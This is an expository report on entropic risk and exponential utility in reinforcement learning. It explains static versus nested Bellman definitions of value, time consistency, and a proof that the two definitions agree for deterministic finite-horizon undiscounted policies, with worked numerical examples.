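# Entropic Risk and Exponential Utility in Reinforcement Learning: Static and Dynamic Definitions of Value, and When They Agree

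## What are exponential utility and entropic risk?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent takes a sequence of actions that change its surroundings, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The usual goal is to maximise the expected total reward. However, an expectation treats a gamble and a sure payment as equal whenever their averages match, which can be unacceptable in medicine or finance. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning therefore uses a criterion that also depends on the spread of outcomes. One of the oldest such criteria applies an exponential function to the total reward before averaging. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, trace it to a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson, and note that many authors still use "risk-sensitive" to mean only this criterion.

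There are two ways to apply the exponential criterion to a sequential problem. The static definition applies it once, to the total reward of a whole run, while the dynamic definition applies it at every step. Both are based on the entropic risk of a single random amount, but they agree in some problems and differ in others.

### Decision processes and the Bellman equation

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s' | s, a) for moving to state s'. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a walker on a grid must reach a goal cell quickly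 without stepping off a cliff, and with probability 0.3 a random direction replaces the one she chose. Her cell is the state, and the directions are the actions.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the time, on the past or on a coin flip; a stationary policy uses the same decision rule at every time step. Given a policy and a starting state, every trajectory (the sequence of states, actions and rewards) has a definite probability. The return is the sum of rewards along the trajectory. When the process runs for a long time or for ever, it is common to shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

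R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy π in state s, written V^π(s), is the expected return from starting in s and following π. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as finding the policy that maximises this value. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a particular action first and then following the policy.

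The return from now on equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next state. Since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, the value has the same structure:

V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ E[V^π(s')]

The best achievable value V⋆ satisfies the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman:

V⋆(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V⋆(s')] }

This equation makes the problem tractable. An MDP with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion deterministic stationary policies, but one pass over the Bellman equation evaluates only 80 state-action pairs, and repeated passes converge to V⋆. Choosing a maximising action in each state then gives an optimal stationary policy. Some of these properties may fail if the expectation is replaced with something else.

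### From utility to certainty equivalent

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate risk aversion with a choice between two lotteries. One pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, and the other pays 50 for sure. Both have mean 50, but most people choose the second.

Expected utility theory, the classical account of such choices, gives the decision-maker an increasing function u that converts amounts of money into utility, and assumes that she maximises E[u(X)] where X is the random amount. If u bends downward, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and she turns down fair gambles. Exponential utility is the family

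u(x) = (exp(βx) − 1) / β, for β ≠ 0.

The slope of the exponential utility function u is exp(βx), which is positive for either sign of β, so the agent always prefers more reward. The second derivative, β exp(βx), has the same sign as β, so the agent is risk-averse when β is negative and risk-seeking when β is positive. Economists measure this curvature with the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of risk aversion, −u''/u', which here equals −β at every x. An agent with exponential utility therefore has the same attitude to risk at every level of wealth. Many economists find this unrealistic as a description of people, but it is convenient for sequential decisions because rewards already received do not change the agent's attitude to risk in later rewards.

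A utility number means little on its own. The certainty equivalent turns it back into money: it is the sure amount with the same utility as the gamble, u⁻¹(E[u(X)]). For the exponential family u⁻¹(y) = (1/β) log(1 + βy). Setting y equal to (E[exp(βX)] − 1)/β makes the ones cancel, which leaves

ρ_β(X) = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)].

This is the entropic risk of X, with ρ₀(X) defined as the mean. The name is slightly misleading because ρ_β is a value, so larger is better.

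For the lottery with β = −0.001, the expectation inside the logarithm is 0.95 + 0.05 × exp(−1) ≈ 0.9684, and ρ_β is about 32.12. This agent would trade the ticket for any sure sum above 32.12, so she takes the 50. An agent with β = +0.001 values the same ticket at 82.42 and keeps it.

Notation varies between papers. Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, follow actuarial custom and put a minus sign in front of β, so that positive β means risk-averse. So do Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, who note that the field has no agreed sign convention. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write γ for the risk parameter and β for the discount factor. In this report, β is the risk parameter, with negative values meaning risk-averse, and γ is the discount factor.

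### Why the logarithm does not change the ranking

Many algorithms drop the logarithm and work with E[exp(βR)] directly, where R is a policy's return. For positive β this doesn't change the ranking of policies, because (1/β) log y increases with y. For negative β it decreases with y, so the ranking reverses. Maximising sign(β) E[exp(βR)] works in both cases, and Marthe and colleagues show that this quantity ranks returns exactly as ρ_β does.

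In the lottery with β = −0.001, the exponential average is 0.9684 for the ticket and exp(−0.05) ≈ 0.9512 for the sure 50. An agent who maximised this average would pick the ticket, the opposite of what a risk-averse agent wants. Maximising values that have been multiplied by β to simplify the formulas causes the same error. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) points out that with γ = 0 and β negative, maximising the scaled score β r(s, a) selects the smallest available reward.

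### Mean, variance and the two extremes

For β near zero, entropic risk is close to a weighted sum of mean and variance. Expand the exponential first:

E[exp(βX)] = 1 + β E[X] + (β²/2) E[X²] + terms of order β³.

Then use log(1 + z) = z − z²/2 + …, which gives

log E[exp(βX)] = β E[X] + (β²/2)(E[X²] − E[X]²) + terms of order β³.

The bracket is the variance. Dividing by β yields

ρ_β(X) = E[X] + (β/2) Var(X) + terms of order β².

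If X is normally distributed, the formula is exact at every β. For other distributions, the remainder can matter. An optimiser compares many payoffs, and the best one may change as β shrinks, so bounding the error for each payoff separately is not quite enough. For a hedging problem, *Restricted Entropic and Quadratic Hedging in the Small-Risk-Aversion Limit* (2026) bounds the error by a constant times β², with the same constant for every payoff the trader can reach.

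The lottery ticket has variance 47,500, and the approximation deteriorates quickly as β moves away from zero:

| β | ρ_β of the ticket | mean + (β/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 5.13 | −187.50 |
| −0.001 | 32.12 | 26.25 |
| −0.0001 | 47.69 | 47.63 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 82.42 | 73.75 |
| 0.01 | 700.51 | 287.50 |

At β = −0.01 the mean-variance score is −187.50, even though the ticket cannot lose anything. The exact entropic value always stays within the range of possible outcomes. This is the practical reason to prefer exponential utility to a variance penalty. Exponential utility accounts for every moment of the distribution, including the strong skew of a lottery ticket's payoffs.

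The middle column also rises with β, and does so for every random amount. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, note that the rise is strict unless X is constant. As β goes to minus infinity ρ_β tends to the worst possible outcome, and as β goes to plus infinity it tends to the best. A short calculation gives the speed. Suppose the worst outcome m has probability p. For negative β, E[exp(βX)] lies between p exp(βm) and exp(βm), and so

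m ≤ ρ_β(X) ≤ m + log(1/p) / |β|.

For the ticket, m is 0 and p is 0.95. At β = −0.01 the upper bound is 5.13, which matches the exact value to two decimals. An agent this risk-averse values the ticket almost entirely by its chance of paying nothing.

On the cliff grid, β determines how close to the edge the walker will go. Marthe and colleagues compute the walker's optimal policies for β from −10 to 10 and prove that, in problems with a fixed number of steps, only finitely many policies are optimal across all values of β. They acknowledge that β is hard to set, since few people know their own coefficient. To make the choice easier, they use Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on rare events, to connect β with tail probabilities. For negative β, it implies that X falls d or more below ρ_β(X) with probability at most exp(−|β|d). With β = −0.1, the return has at most a 5% chance of falling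 30 or more below the entropic risk.

### Convex but not coherent

Two elementary properties do most of the work in dynamic problems. The first is monotonicity: if X never exceeds Y, then ρ_β(X) ≤ ρ_β(Y). The second is shift additivity. Adding a sure amount c multiplies E[exp(βX)] by exp(βc), the logarithm turns that factor into βc, and dividing by β leaves

ρ_β(X + c) = ρ_β(X) + c.

A gift of 500 raises the ticket's value from 32.12 to 532.12 and the sure 50 to 550, so the choice between them doesn't change. The entropic risk of a sum of independent amounts is also the sum of their entropic risks, because the expectation of a product of independent factors is the product of their expectations. Two tickets from separate draws are worth 64.23 together at β = −0.001, twice the value of one.

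Financial mathematicians classify risk measures by further axioms. They count risk as the capital a bank must add to make a position acceptable, so in their bookkeeping the entropic risk measure is −ρ_β with β negative. A convex risk measure is one that never penalises diversification. Translated back into values, the condition is

ρ_β(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ λ ρ_β(X) + (1 − λ) ρ_β(Y), for λ between 0 and 1.

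For negative β, Hölder's inequality proves that a mix of two gambles is worth at least the weighted average of their separate values. At β = −0.001, for example, half a share in each of two independent tickets is worth 39.74, while one whole ticket is worth 32.12. For positive β the inequality reverses, so a risk-seeking agent prefers not to spread her bets.

Coherence adds positive homogeneity, the requirement that scaling a position scales its risk by the same factor. Entropic risk does not meet this requirement, so doubling the prize to 2000 raises the ticket's value from 32.12 to only 44.20, not 64.23. Marthe and colleagues call this a problem in finance, where a change of currency should not change a decision, though they add that MDPs usually have normalised rewards. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, instead consider coherence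 questionable from a financial point of view, because an acceptable position stays acceptable however much it is scaled up. The currency objection is the weaker of the two, because β is measured in units of one over reward and has to be converted along with the money. The lack of positive homogeneity does matter once a discount factor shrinks rewards over time.

### The adversary who pays to distort the odds

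The word "entropic" comes from a second formula for the same quantity. Let P be the true probability law of X and Q any alternative law. The relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q, P) is the average of log(Q/P) under Q. It is zero when the two laws coincide, positive otherwise, and infinite if Q allows something that P rules out. For negative β,

ρ_β(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + KL(Q, P) / |β| }.

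One can read this as a game in which an adversary chooses the outcome probabilities to make the agent do badly, but must give the agent an added reward of 1/|β| for each unit of relative entropy of those probabilities from the original ones. Entropic risk is the agent's expected total, including the added reward, when the adversary plays optimally.

The proof takes a few lines. Define the tilted law Q_β by multiplying each outcome's probability by exp(βx) and dividing by E[exp(βX)] so that the total is one. For negative β this shifts weight towards bad outcomes. Writing out the logarithm in KL(Q, Q_β) gives

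KL(Q, Q_β) = KL(Q, P) − β E_Q[X] + log E[exp(βX)].

Divide by |β| and rearrange:

E_Q[X] + KL(Q, P) / |β| = ρ_β(X) + KL(Q, Q_β) / |β|.

The last term is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q_β, so the minimum is ρ_β(X), and the tilted law attains it. If the adversary chooses any other distortion Q, the value is higher by KL(Q, Q_β)/|β|. Jonnalagadda and colleagues use the same identity when they replace the exponential average with a bound that a learning algorithm can estimate.

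For the lottery ticket at β = −0.001, the adversary does best by cutting the chance of winning from 5% to about 1.9%. This lowers the ticket's mean to 18.99 and adds a penalty of 13.12, for a total of 32.12 after rounding. Leaving the odds alone would give a total of 50, and cutting the chance of winning to zero would bring the mean to zero but add a penalty of 51.29. At β = −0.01 the penalty for any given change in the odds is ten times smaller. Removing all chance of winning then adds a penalty of only 5.13, and the adversary comes close to doing so. ρ_β falls as β becomes more negative because the adversary has the same options with smaller penalties. For positive β, the formula becomes a maximum of E_Q[X] − KL(Q, P)/β, and the adversary becomes a benefactor who shifts the odds in the agent's favour, with a penalty subtracted for the change.

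The formula gives a reason besides dislike of variance to use a negative β, which is that the agent's model of the world may be wrong. In that case, ρ_β is a pessimistic estimate that gives more weight to small errors in the model than to large ones. In an MDP, the model is the table of transition probabilities, and *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) links the exponential criterion to the worst long-run average cost when those probabilities may vary within a fixed limit on relative entropy.

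Replacing the penalty on KL(Q, P) with a fixed limit also restores coherence. Föllmer and Knispel study the lowest mean of X over all laws Q with KL(Q, P) ≤ c, and show that it equals the largest value of ρ_β(X) − c/|β| over negative β. Marthe and colleagues call this quantity entropic value at risk and use it as a conservative approximation to the average of the worst few per cent of returns. To compute it, they have to solve the entropic problem for a range of β.

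## What do "static" and "dynamic" value mean?

The static value applies ρ_β once, to the whole return, and the dynamic value applies it at every step. Both definitions are simplest for a process with a fixed number of steps H and no discounting.

### The static definition

Suppose a policy π takes action a in state s at step h with probability π_h(a | s), and write r_h for the reward at step h. The static value of state s at step h is the entropic risk of all the rewards from that step on:

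V_h(s) = (1/β) log E[ exp(β (r_h + r_{h+1} + … + r_H)) | s_h = s ].

The expectation is over the transitions from step h onwards, as well as the actions if the policy randomises and the rewards if they are random. If the process always starts in the same state s₁, the policy's overall score is V₁(s₁), the entropic risk of the whole return.

A courier has a three-step job, and β = −0.1. At step 1 she earns 5 for collecting a parcel, then finds a clear road or a traffic jam with equal probability. At step 2 she earns 10 if the road is clear, because she has time for an extra job, and nothing if she is in the jam. At step 3 she earns 20 if the parcel arrives on time and nothing if it is late. It arrives on time with probability 0.9 on the clear road and 0.5 in the jam.

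| Road | Delivery | Probability | Return R | exp(−0.1 R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | on time | 0.45 | 35 | 0.0302 |
| clear | late | 0.05 | 15 | 0.2231 |
| jam | on time | 0.25 | 25 | 0.0821 |
| jam | late | 0.25 | 5 | 0.6065 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is 0.1969, so the static value is −10 × log 0.1969 ≈ 16.25, compared with a mean return of 24. The worst trajectory has a probability of only 0.25, but it accounts for 77% of the exponential average.

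Delage (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* that the advantage of static risk measures is that they are easy to interpret. The courier's 16.25 summarizes the distribution of one quantity, her total pay.

### The dynamic definition

The dynamic value starts from V_{H+1}(s) = 0 for every state, since no rewards remain after the last step. For h = H, H − 1, …, 1 it then sets

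Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) exp(β V_{h+1}(s')),

V_h(s) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) Q_h(s, a).

The first line is the ordinary Bellman recursion with ρ_β in place of the expectation over next states. The second line averages over the policy's actions in the usual way. Substituting the equations into each other for a policy that never randomises gives

V₁ = r₁ + ρ_β( r₂ + ρ_β( r₃ + … + ρ_β(r_H) … )),

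where each ρ_β is conditional on the state and action one step earlier. This shape is the reason many papers call the dynamic value "nested" or "recursive".

The courier's last step is worth 20 if she is on time and 0 if she is late. On the clear road, the value is 10 plus the entropic risk of a 90% chance of 20, which is 10 + 15.06 = 25.06. In the jam, the value is the entropic risk of a 50% chance of 20, which is 5.66. At the start, the value is 5 plus the entropic risk of equal chances of 25.06 and 5.66, which is 5 + 11.25 = 16.25.

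This equals the static value. The two definitions always agree when the policy is deterministic, the starting state is fixed, rewards are known numbers and there is no discounting. However, the recursion can take much less computation. A process with 20 states and 10 steps can have 512 billion trajectories from one starting state, while the recursion computes only 200 values, one for each pair of a state and a step.

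"Step by step" can also mean taking the entropic risk of each step's reward separately and adding the results, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz list as a third way to measure risk over time. For the courier, this gives 5 + 3.80 + 9.30, or about 18.1. This is too high because the jam both makes her lose the extra job and makes a late delivery more likely, and adding separate risks ignores that link. The dynamic value accounts for this link because the value of being in the jam already includes the risk of a late delivery.

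Reinforcement learning papers usually use "dynamic" and "nested" as synonyms, but "dynamic" has a broader meaning in mathematical finance. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, define a dynamic risk measure as any sequence of risk assessments, one for each time, each using the information available by then. The measure doesn't have to be nested, and assessments at different times may conflict. Under this definition, the static values V₁, V₂, …, V_H also form a dynamic risk measure.

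### Choices hidden in the recursion

The static definition applies ρ_β to the whole return, so it treats every source of randomness in the return alike. The recursion applies ρ_β only to the next state, so anyone defining it must also choose how to handle the other sources.

**Random actions.** The recursion above takes a plain average over actions. An agent who flips a coin between an action worth 10 and one worth 0 therefore gives the coin flip a value of 5. If the environment flipped the same coin, she would value it at only 3.80 with β = −0.1. Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, put the action inside the exponential average instead. Without discounting, their equation for evaluating a policy amounts to

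V_h(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a π_h(a | s) exp(β Q_h(s, a)),

which values both coins at 3.80. Delage's nested definition also counts random actions as part of the risk. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz avoid the question by letting policies be deterministic functions of the history.

The agent gains nothing by randomising in either version, because neither the plain average of Q-values nor their entropic risk can exceed the largest Q-value. For some other risk measures, a randomised policy may be strictly better than every deterministic one, as *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2012) shows.

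The recursion treats r_h(s, a) as a known number and leaves it outside ρ_β. If the reward is random, the modeller can replace it with its mean, take its entropic risk separately, or take the entropic risk of the sum of the reward and the next state's value. Suppose that with equal probability the agent gets a reward of 10 and moves to a state worth 0, or gets a reward of 0 and moves to a state worth 10. The total is always 10. At β = −0.1, using the mean reward gives 5 + 3.80 = 8.80, adding two separate entropic risks gives 7.60, and taking the entropic risk of the sum gives the correct 10. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) also applies a risk measure to the sum of the random reward and the next state's value.

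The recursion ends with a value V₁(s) for each possible starting state. If the starting state is random, the modeller can average these values or take their entropic risk. For example, if the starting state is equally likely to be worth 20 or 0, the average is 10 and the entropic risk at β = −0.1 is 5.66. The static approach involves the same choice, because one can apply ρ_β to the return across all starting states or average their separate static values.

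### Time consistency

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a decision problem time-consistent if an agent's original plan is still optimal when, after some steps, she solves the remaining problem again from the state she has reached. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, trace the idea to Richard Bellman's original work on dynamic programming.

A mean-variance criterion lacks this property. Suppose an agent scores a gamble by its mean minus 0.1 times its variance. She gets nothing if a coin lands tails, and chooses between a sure 20 and a sure 10 if it lands heads. Before the flip, the plan to take 20 has mean 10 and variance 100, so it scores 0. The plan to take 10 has mean 5 and variance 25, so it scores 2.5. She therefore plans to take 10, but after heads both amounts are certain and she prefers 20. An agent with entropic risk at β = −0.1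 values the two plans at 5.66 and 3.80 before the flip, so she plans to take 20, and she still prefers 20 after heads.

Rojas and Lee's condition for risk measures is that if X is worth no more than Y at time t + 1, whatever has happened by then, X must also be worth no more than Y at time t. They suggest asking whether the agent can change her mind about something's relative risk when new information arrives. If she can, the measure is not time-consistent. The mean-variance score is not time-consistent because taking 20 is at least as good as taking 10 after the flip, whatever the outcome, but scores lower before it.

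### Why a Bellman recursion secures it

The argument works backwards from the last step. Suppose one policy π⋆ already achieves the highest possible value V⋆_{h+1}(s') in every state at step h + 1. Any other policy π has a value V^π_{h+1}(s') that is no higher in any of those states. Since entropic risk is monotone,

r_h(s, a) + ρ_β(V^π_{h+1}(s')) ≤ r_h(s, a) + ρ_β(V⋆_{h+1}(s')) for every state s and action a.

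So the best choice at step h is to take the action with the largest right-hand side and then follow π⋆. The extended policy is then optimal in every state at step h as well. Repeating this argument back to h = 1 gives one policy that is optimal in every state at every step. If the agent stops at step 5 and solves the rest of the problem again, she solves the same equations for steps 5 to H and gets the same actions.

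The whole argument depends on monotonicity, and a recursion without it can fail. In the coin example, an agent who applies the mean-variance score step by step, working backwards, takes the 20 after heads. Her score at the start is then 0, although the policy of taking 10 would score 2.5 under the same recursion.

Entropic risk with a finite β is also strictly monotone, because raising the value of any state that the process reaches with positive probability raises ρ_β. Every plan that is optimal at the start therefore stays optimal in every state the agent can reach, since a better continuation in any of those states would have improved the whole plan. This fails in the limit of extreme risk aversion, where the agent looks only at the worst outcome. In the coin example, the worst outcome is 0 whether she plans to take 20 or 10, so both plans are optimal before the flip, but only taking 20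 is optimal after heads. The backward recursion always finds the plan that takes 20, so a consistent optimal plan still exists.

The converse also holds: a time-consistent measure has to be nested. Ruszczyński and Zhang give the result, which Ruszczyński proved in 2010, for costs, and it reads the same way for rewards. Let W_h(r_h, …, r_H) be the value at step h of a stream of rewards. They assume that

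- a stream of zeros is worth zero;
- higher rewards never lower the value;
- the current reward is known and adds on directly: W_h(r_h, r_{h+1}, …) = r_h + W_h(0, r_{h+1}, …).

Let C = W_{h+1}(r_{h+1}, …, r_H) be the value of the later rewards as seen from step h + 1. Compare the stream (0, r_{h+1}, …, r_H) with the stream (0, C, 0, …, 0), which pays C at step h + 1 and nothing afterwards. At step h + 1 both are worth C. Time consistency, applied in each direction, then makes them worth the same at step h. So

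W_h(r_h, …, r_H) = r_h + ρ_h(C),

where ρ_h(C) is the value at step h of the single payment C one step later. Applying the same reasoning to C, and so on to the end, gives the nested formula. The entropic recursion satisfies all three assumptions. For the entropic family one can also check consistency directly. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) states it as a tower property: the entropic risk of an amount given today's information equals the entropic risk, given today's information, of its entropic risk tomorrow.

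### Consistent with which later problem?

The definition of time consistency depends on what the agent tries to achieve when she solves the problem again at a later stage. Shapiro and Pichler call Bellman's principle "rather vague" because it doesn't specify which criterion applies then. For example, an agent who maximises the expected utility of her total reward could keep counting what she has already earned, or she could start again from zero. Under most utility functions, these two problems have different solutions. Her original plan stays optimal if she keeps counting, but it may not if she starts from zero.

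Without discounting, exponential utility removes this difficulty, because shift additivity means that the amount already earned does not affect which policy is best. *Distributional Deep Hedging* makes the same point about a trader's accumulated profit and loss, which drops out of the recursion. For other preferences, the static objective still has a recursion, but on a larger state, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz build by adding the rewards collected so far and the current discount weight. *Dynamic consistency for stochastic optimal control problems* also links consistency to the choice of state variable. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) adds that a static risk measure can have more than one set of dynamic equations, and that the choice of set determines for which later problems a policy remains optimal.

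Calling static objectives "time-inconsistent" therefore means that the plan may stop being optimal if the agent later applies the same risk measure, with the same parameter, to the remaining rewards alone.

### Where the two formulations come from

Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) models a decision-maker with a constant attitude to risk who receives money from a Markov process and wants the highest certainty equivalent for the total. This is the static objective. It assumes shift additivity, which Howard and Matheson called the delta property (summarised by the blogger yfflood (2024), in *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes*). Only linear and exponential utility functions have this property.

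To solve the problem, Howard and Matheson used a backward recursion. Let v_n(i) be the certainty equivalent of being in state i with n steps left, p_ij the probability of moving from i to j, and r_ij the reward for that move. In the notation used here,

exp(β v_{n+1}(i)) = Σ_j p_ij exp(β (r_ij + v_n(j))).

The dynamic definition treats each state as a lottery, where each prize is the reward for a transition plus the certainty equivalent of the next state. The reward is inside the risk measure because it depends on which state comes next. Without discounting and over a finite number of steps, this recursion computes the static objective, so the two definitions give the same value.

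The difference began to matter when researchers added a discount factor. Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) keeps the exponential utility of the whole stream and aims to capture both risk and time preferences. According to its abstract, the formulation implies an interpretation of the decision process "which is not sequential", and the optimal policies are not necessarily stationary.

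A year earlier, Porteus (1975) had taken the other route in *On the Optimality of Structured Policies in Countable Stage Decision Processes*, a general theory of multi-stage decisions that also covered stochastic games and inventory problems. He wanted conditions under which Bellman's equations have a unique solution and simple policies are optimal, and risk-sensitive processes with constant risk aversion were one application. Thoppe and colleagues describe his key requirement as consistency between stages, which keeps the risk parameter the same at every step of the recursion. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the direct discounted objective makes the effective risk parameter change from stage to stage, and that Porteus's criterion avoids this. The resulting fixed-risk recursion has an optimal stationary policy, but it defines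 a different objective from the exponential utility of the discounted return.

Economists developed recursive values for another purpose. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe how Kreps and Porteus (1978), and then Epstein and Zin (1989) for an infinite horizon, defined the value of a lifetime recursively so that separate parameters could govern attitudes to risk and the willingness to shift consumption over time. Weil (1993) used the exponential certainty equivalent in the same kind of recursion.

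Nested risk measures in their modern form come from finance and stochastic programming, where researchers wanted to apply measures such as the average of the worst outcomes to problems with many periods. Andrzej Ruszczyński brought this work to decision processes in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009, published in a journal in 2010). He introduced Markov risk measures, which are nested measures whose value for the remaining rewards depends only on the current state, as long as the policy does too. Without this restriction, a nested measure could depend on the whole history, so dynamic programming would need a value for every possible history. With it, he derived Bellman-type equations for finite and discounted infinite horizons, and value iteration and policy iteration methods to solve them.

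## When do the two definitions give the same number, and why?

The courier's static and dynamic values were both 16.25. The two definitions agree in every problem that meets six conditions:

- the process runs for a fixed, finite number of steps H;
- there is no discounting (γ = 1);
- the same β applies at every step;
- the reward r_h(s, a) is a known number once the step, state and action are known;
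- the policy is deterministic, so π_h(s) is a single action;
- the process always starts in the same state s₁.

Under these conditions, the static value of a policy equals its dynamic value, whether β is negative or positive. The equality holds in every state at every step:

V_h^stat(s) = V_h^dyn(s) for every s and h.

Zhang, Chen and Huang (2024), in *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation*, state this result and prove it by induction.

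The equality holds without a fixed starting state, which only ensures that the policy's overall score is V₁(s₁). The policy may change from step to step. It may also depend on the past, in which case each history has its own value, and the proof below works with "history" in place of "state".

The two definitions also have the same optimal value and the same deterministic optimal policies, because they give every deterministic policy the same value and randomising never helps under either definition. The dynamic recursion therefore solves the static problem. Marthe and colleagues report that finding an optimal policy this way takes on the order of S²AH operations, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

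### The tower property

Most of the proof rests on one fact about entropic risk. Let X be a random amount, and let Y be some information that the agent receives before she learns X. Write ρ_β(X | Y) for the entropic risk of X once she knows Y. Before she knows Y, this is itself a random amount, so she can take its entropic risk too. The tower property is the statement that

ρ_β(ρ_β(X | Y)) = ρ_β(X).

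To prove it, start with the inner term, (1/β) log E[exp(βX) | Y]. The outer risk measure multiplies this by β and takes the exponential, which cancels both the 1/β and the logarithm:

exp(β ρ_β(X | Y)) = E[exp(βX) | Y].

Averaging over Y then gives E[exp(βX)], because the average of conditional averages is the overall average. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives ρ_β(X).

The cancellation needs the same β inside and outside. If the inner parameter is β′ and the outer one is β, the outer exponential produces E[exp(β′X) | Y] raised to the power β/β′, and averaging over Y no longer gives E[exp(βX)]. *Dynamic risk measures* (Acciaio and Penner, 2010) studies this case for risk-averse agents whose parameter changes over time. It shows that if the parameters are fixed in advance, entropic risk is time-consistent only when they are all equal. If the agent will be less risk-averse tomorrow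 than today, the nested value is at least as high as the value from applying today's parameter directly to X.

Few other risk measures have the tower property. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) credits the uniqueness result to Kupper and Schachermayer (2009).

### The proof by backward induction

Let R_h be the sum of the rewards from step h to the end. At step H + 1 no rewards remain, so both values are zero in every state. A finite horizon is necessary here because it provides the base case for the induction.

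Now suppose the two values agree in every state at step h + 1. Take any state s at step h, and let a = π_h(s) and r = r_h(s, a). The dynamic definition averages over the policy's actions, but a deterministic policy has only one, so

V_h^dyn(s) = r + (1/β) log Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) exp(β V_{h+1}^dyn(s')).

By the induction hypothesis, V_{h+1}^dyn(s') can be replaced with V_{h+1}^stat(s'), which is (1/β) log E[exp(βR_{h+1}) | s_{h+1} = s']. The exponential then cancels the logarithm:

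V_h^dyn(s) = r + (1/β) log Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) E[exp(βR_{h+1}) | s_{h+1} = s'].

The next step uses the Markov property. Once the process is in s', the later rewards do not depend on how it got there, so the expectation in the sum stays the same if one also conditions on s_h = s. The sum is then an average of conditional averages, and equals the overall average from state s:

V_h^dyn(s) = r + (1/β) log E[exp(βR_{h+1}) | s_h = s].

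Finally, r is a known number, so shift additivity allows it to move inside the risk measure:

V_h^dyn(s) = (1/β) log E[exp(β(r + R_{h+1})) | s_h = s].

Without discounting, r + R_{h+1} = R_h, so the right-hand side is V_h^stat(s). The two values therefore agree at step h as well, and repeating the argument back to h = 1 completes the proof.

Zhang and colleagues write their version for a general utility function U, with exponential utility as the main case. They attribute the equality to the facts that a sure reward is its own certainty equivalent and that later rewards depend on the past only through the next state. Both facts hold for every increasing utility function, so they don't fully explain the equality. The proof also moves the reward inside the certainty equivalent, which requires shift additivity, a property that only linear and exponential utility have.

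### A worked example

Let β = −1. The starting state gives a reward of 1 and leads to A or B with equal probability. State A gives a reward of 0, and then the agent gets 0 or 4 with equal probability. State B gives a reward of 2, and then the agent gets 1 for sure.

For the static value, list the possible trajectories:

| Route | Probability | Return R | exp(−R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3679 |
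| A, then 4 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| B, then 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.0183 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is 0.1028, so the static value is −log 0.1028 ≈ 2.275, compared with a mean return of 3.5.

The dynamic value starts from the end. State A is worth

V(A) = 0 − log(½ exp(0) + ½ exp(−4)) ≈ 0.675,

and state B, which involves no risk, is worth V(B) = 2 + 1 = 3. The starting state is then worth

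1 − log(½ exp(−0.675) + ½ exp(−3)) ≈ 1 + 1.275 = 2.275.

The gamble at A has a mean of 2, but the agent values it at only 0.675. If she used the mean as V(A) and applied entropic risk only to the move from the start, she would get 3.380, which is much too high.

The example also shows why β must stay the same. If the agent uses β = −1 at the start but β = −0.5 at A, then A is worth 1.132 and the start is worth 2.682. The static value of the start is 2.275 at β = −1 and 2.856 at β = −0.5, so the mixed recursion gives a value that matches neither. That value is above 2.275, as Acciaio and Penner's inequality requires.

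If the agent can choose at A between the gamble and a sure 1, working backwards means comparing the gamble's value of 0.675 with 1, so the agent takes the sure 1. This raises the value of the start to 2.566. The static definition gives the same value, because the return is now 2 or 4 with equal probability and its entropic risk is 2.566. The agent gives up the gamble under either definition, even though this lowers its mean return from 3.5 to 3.

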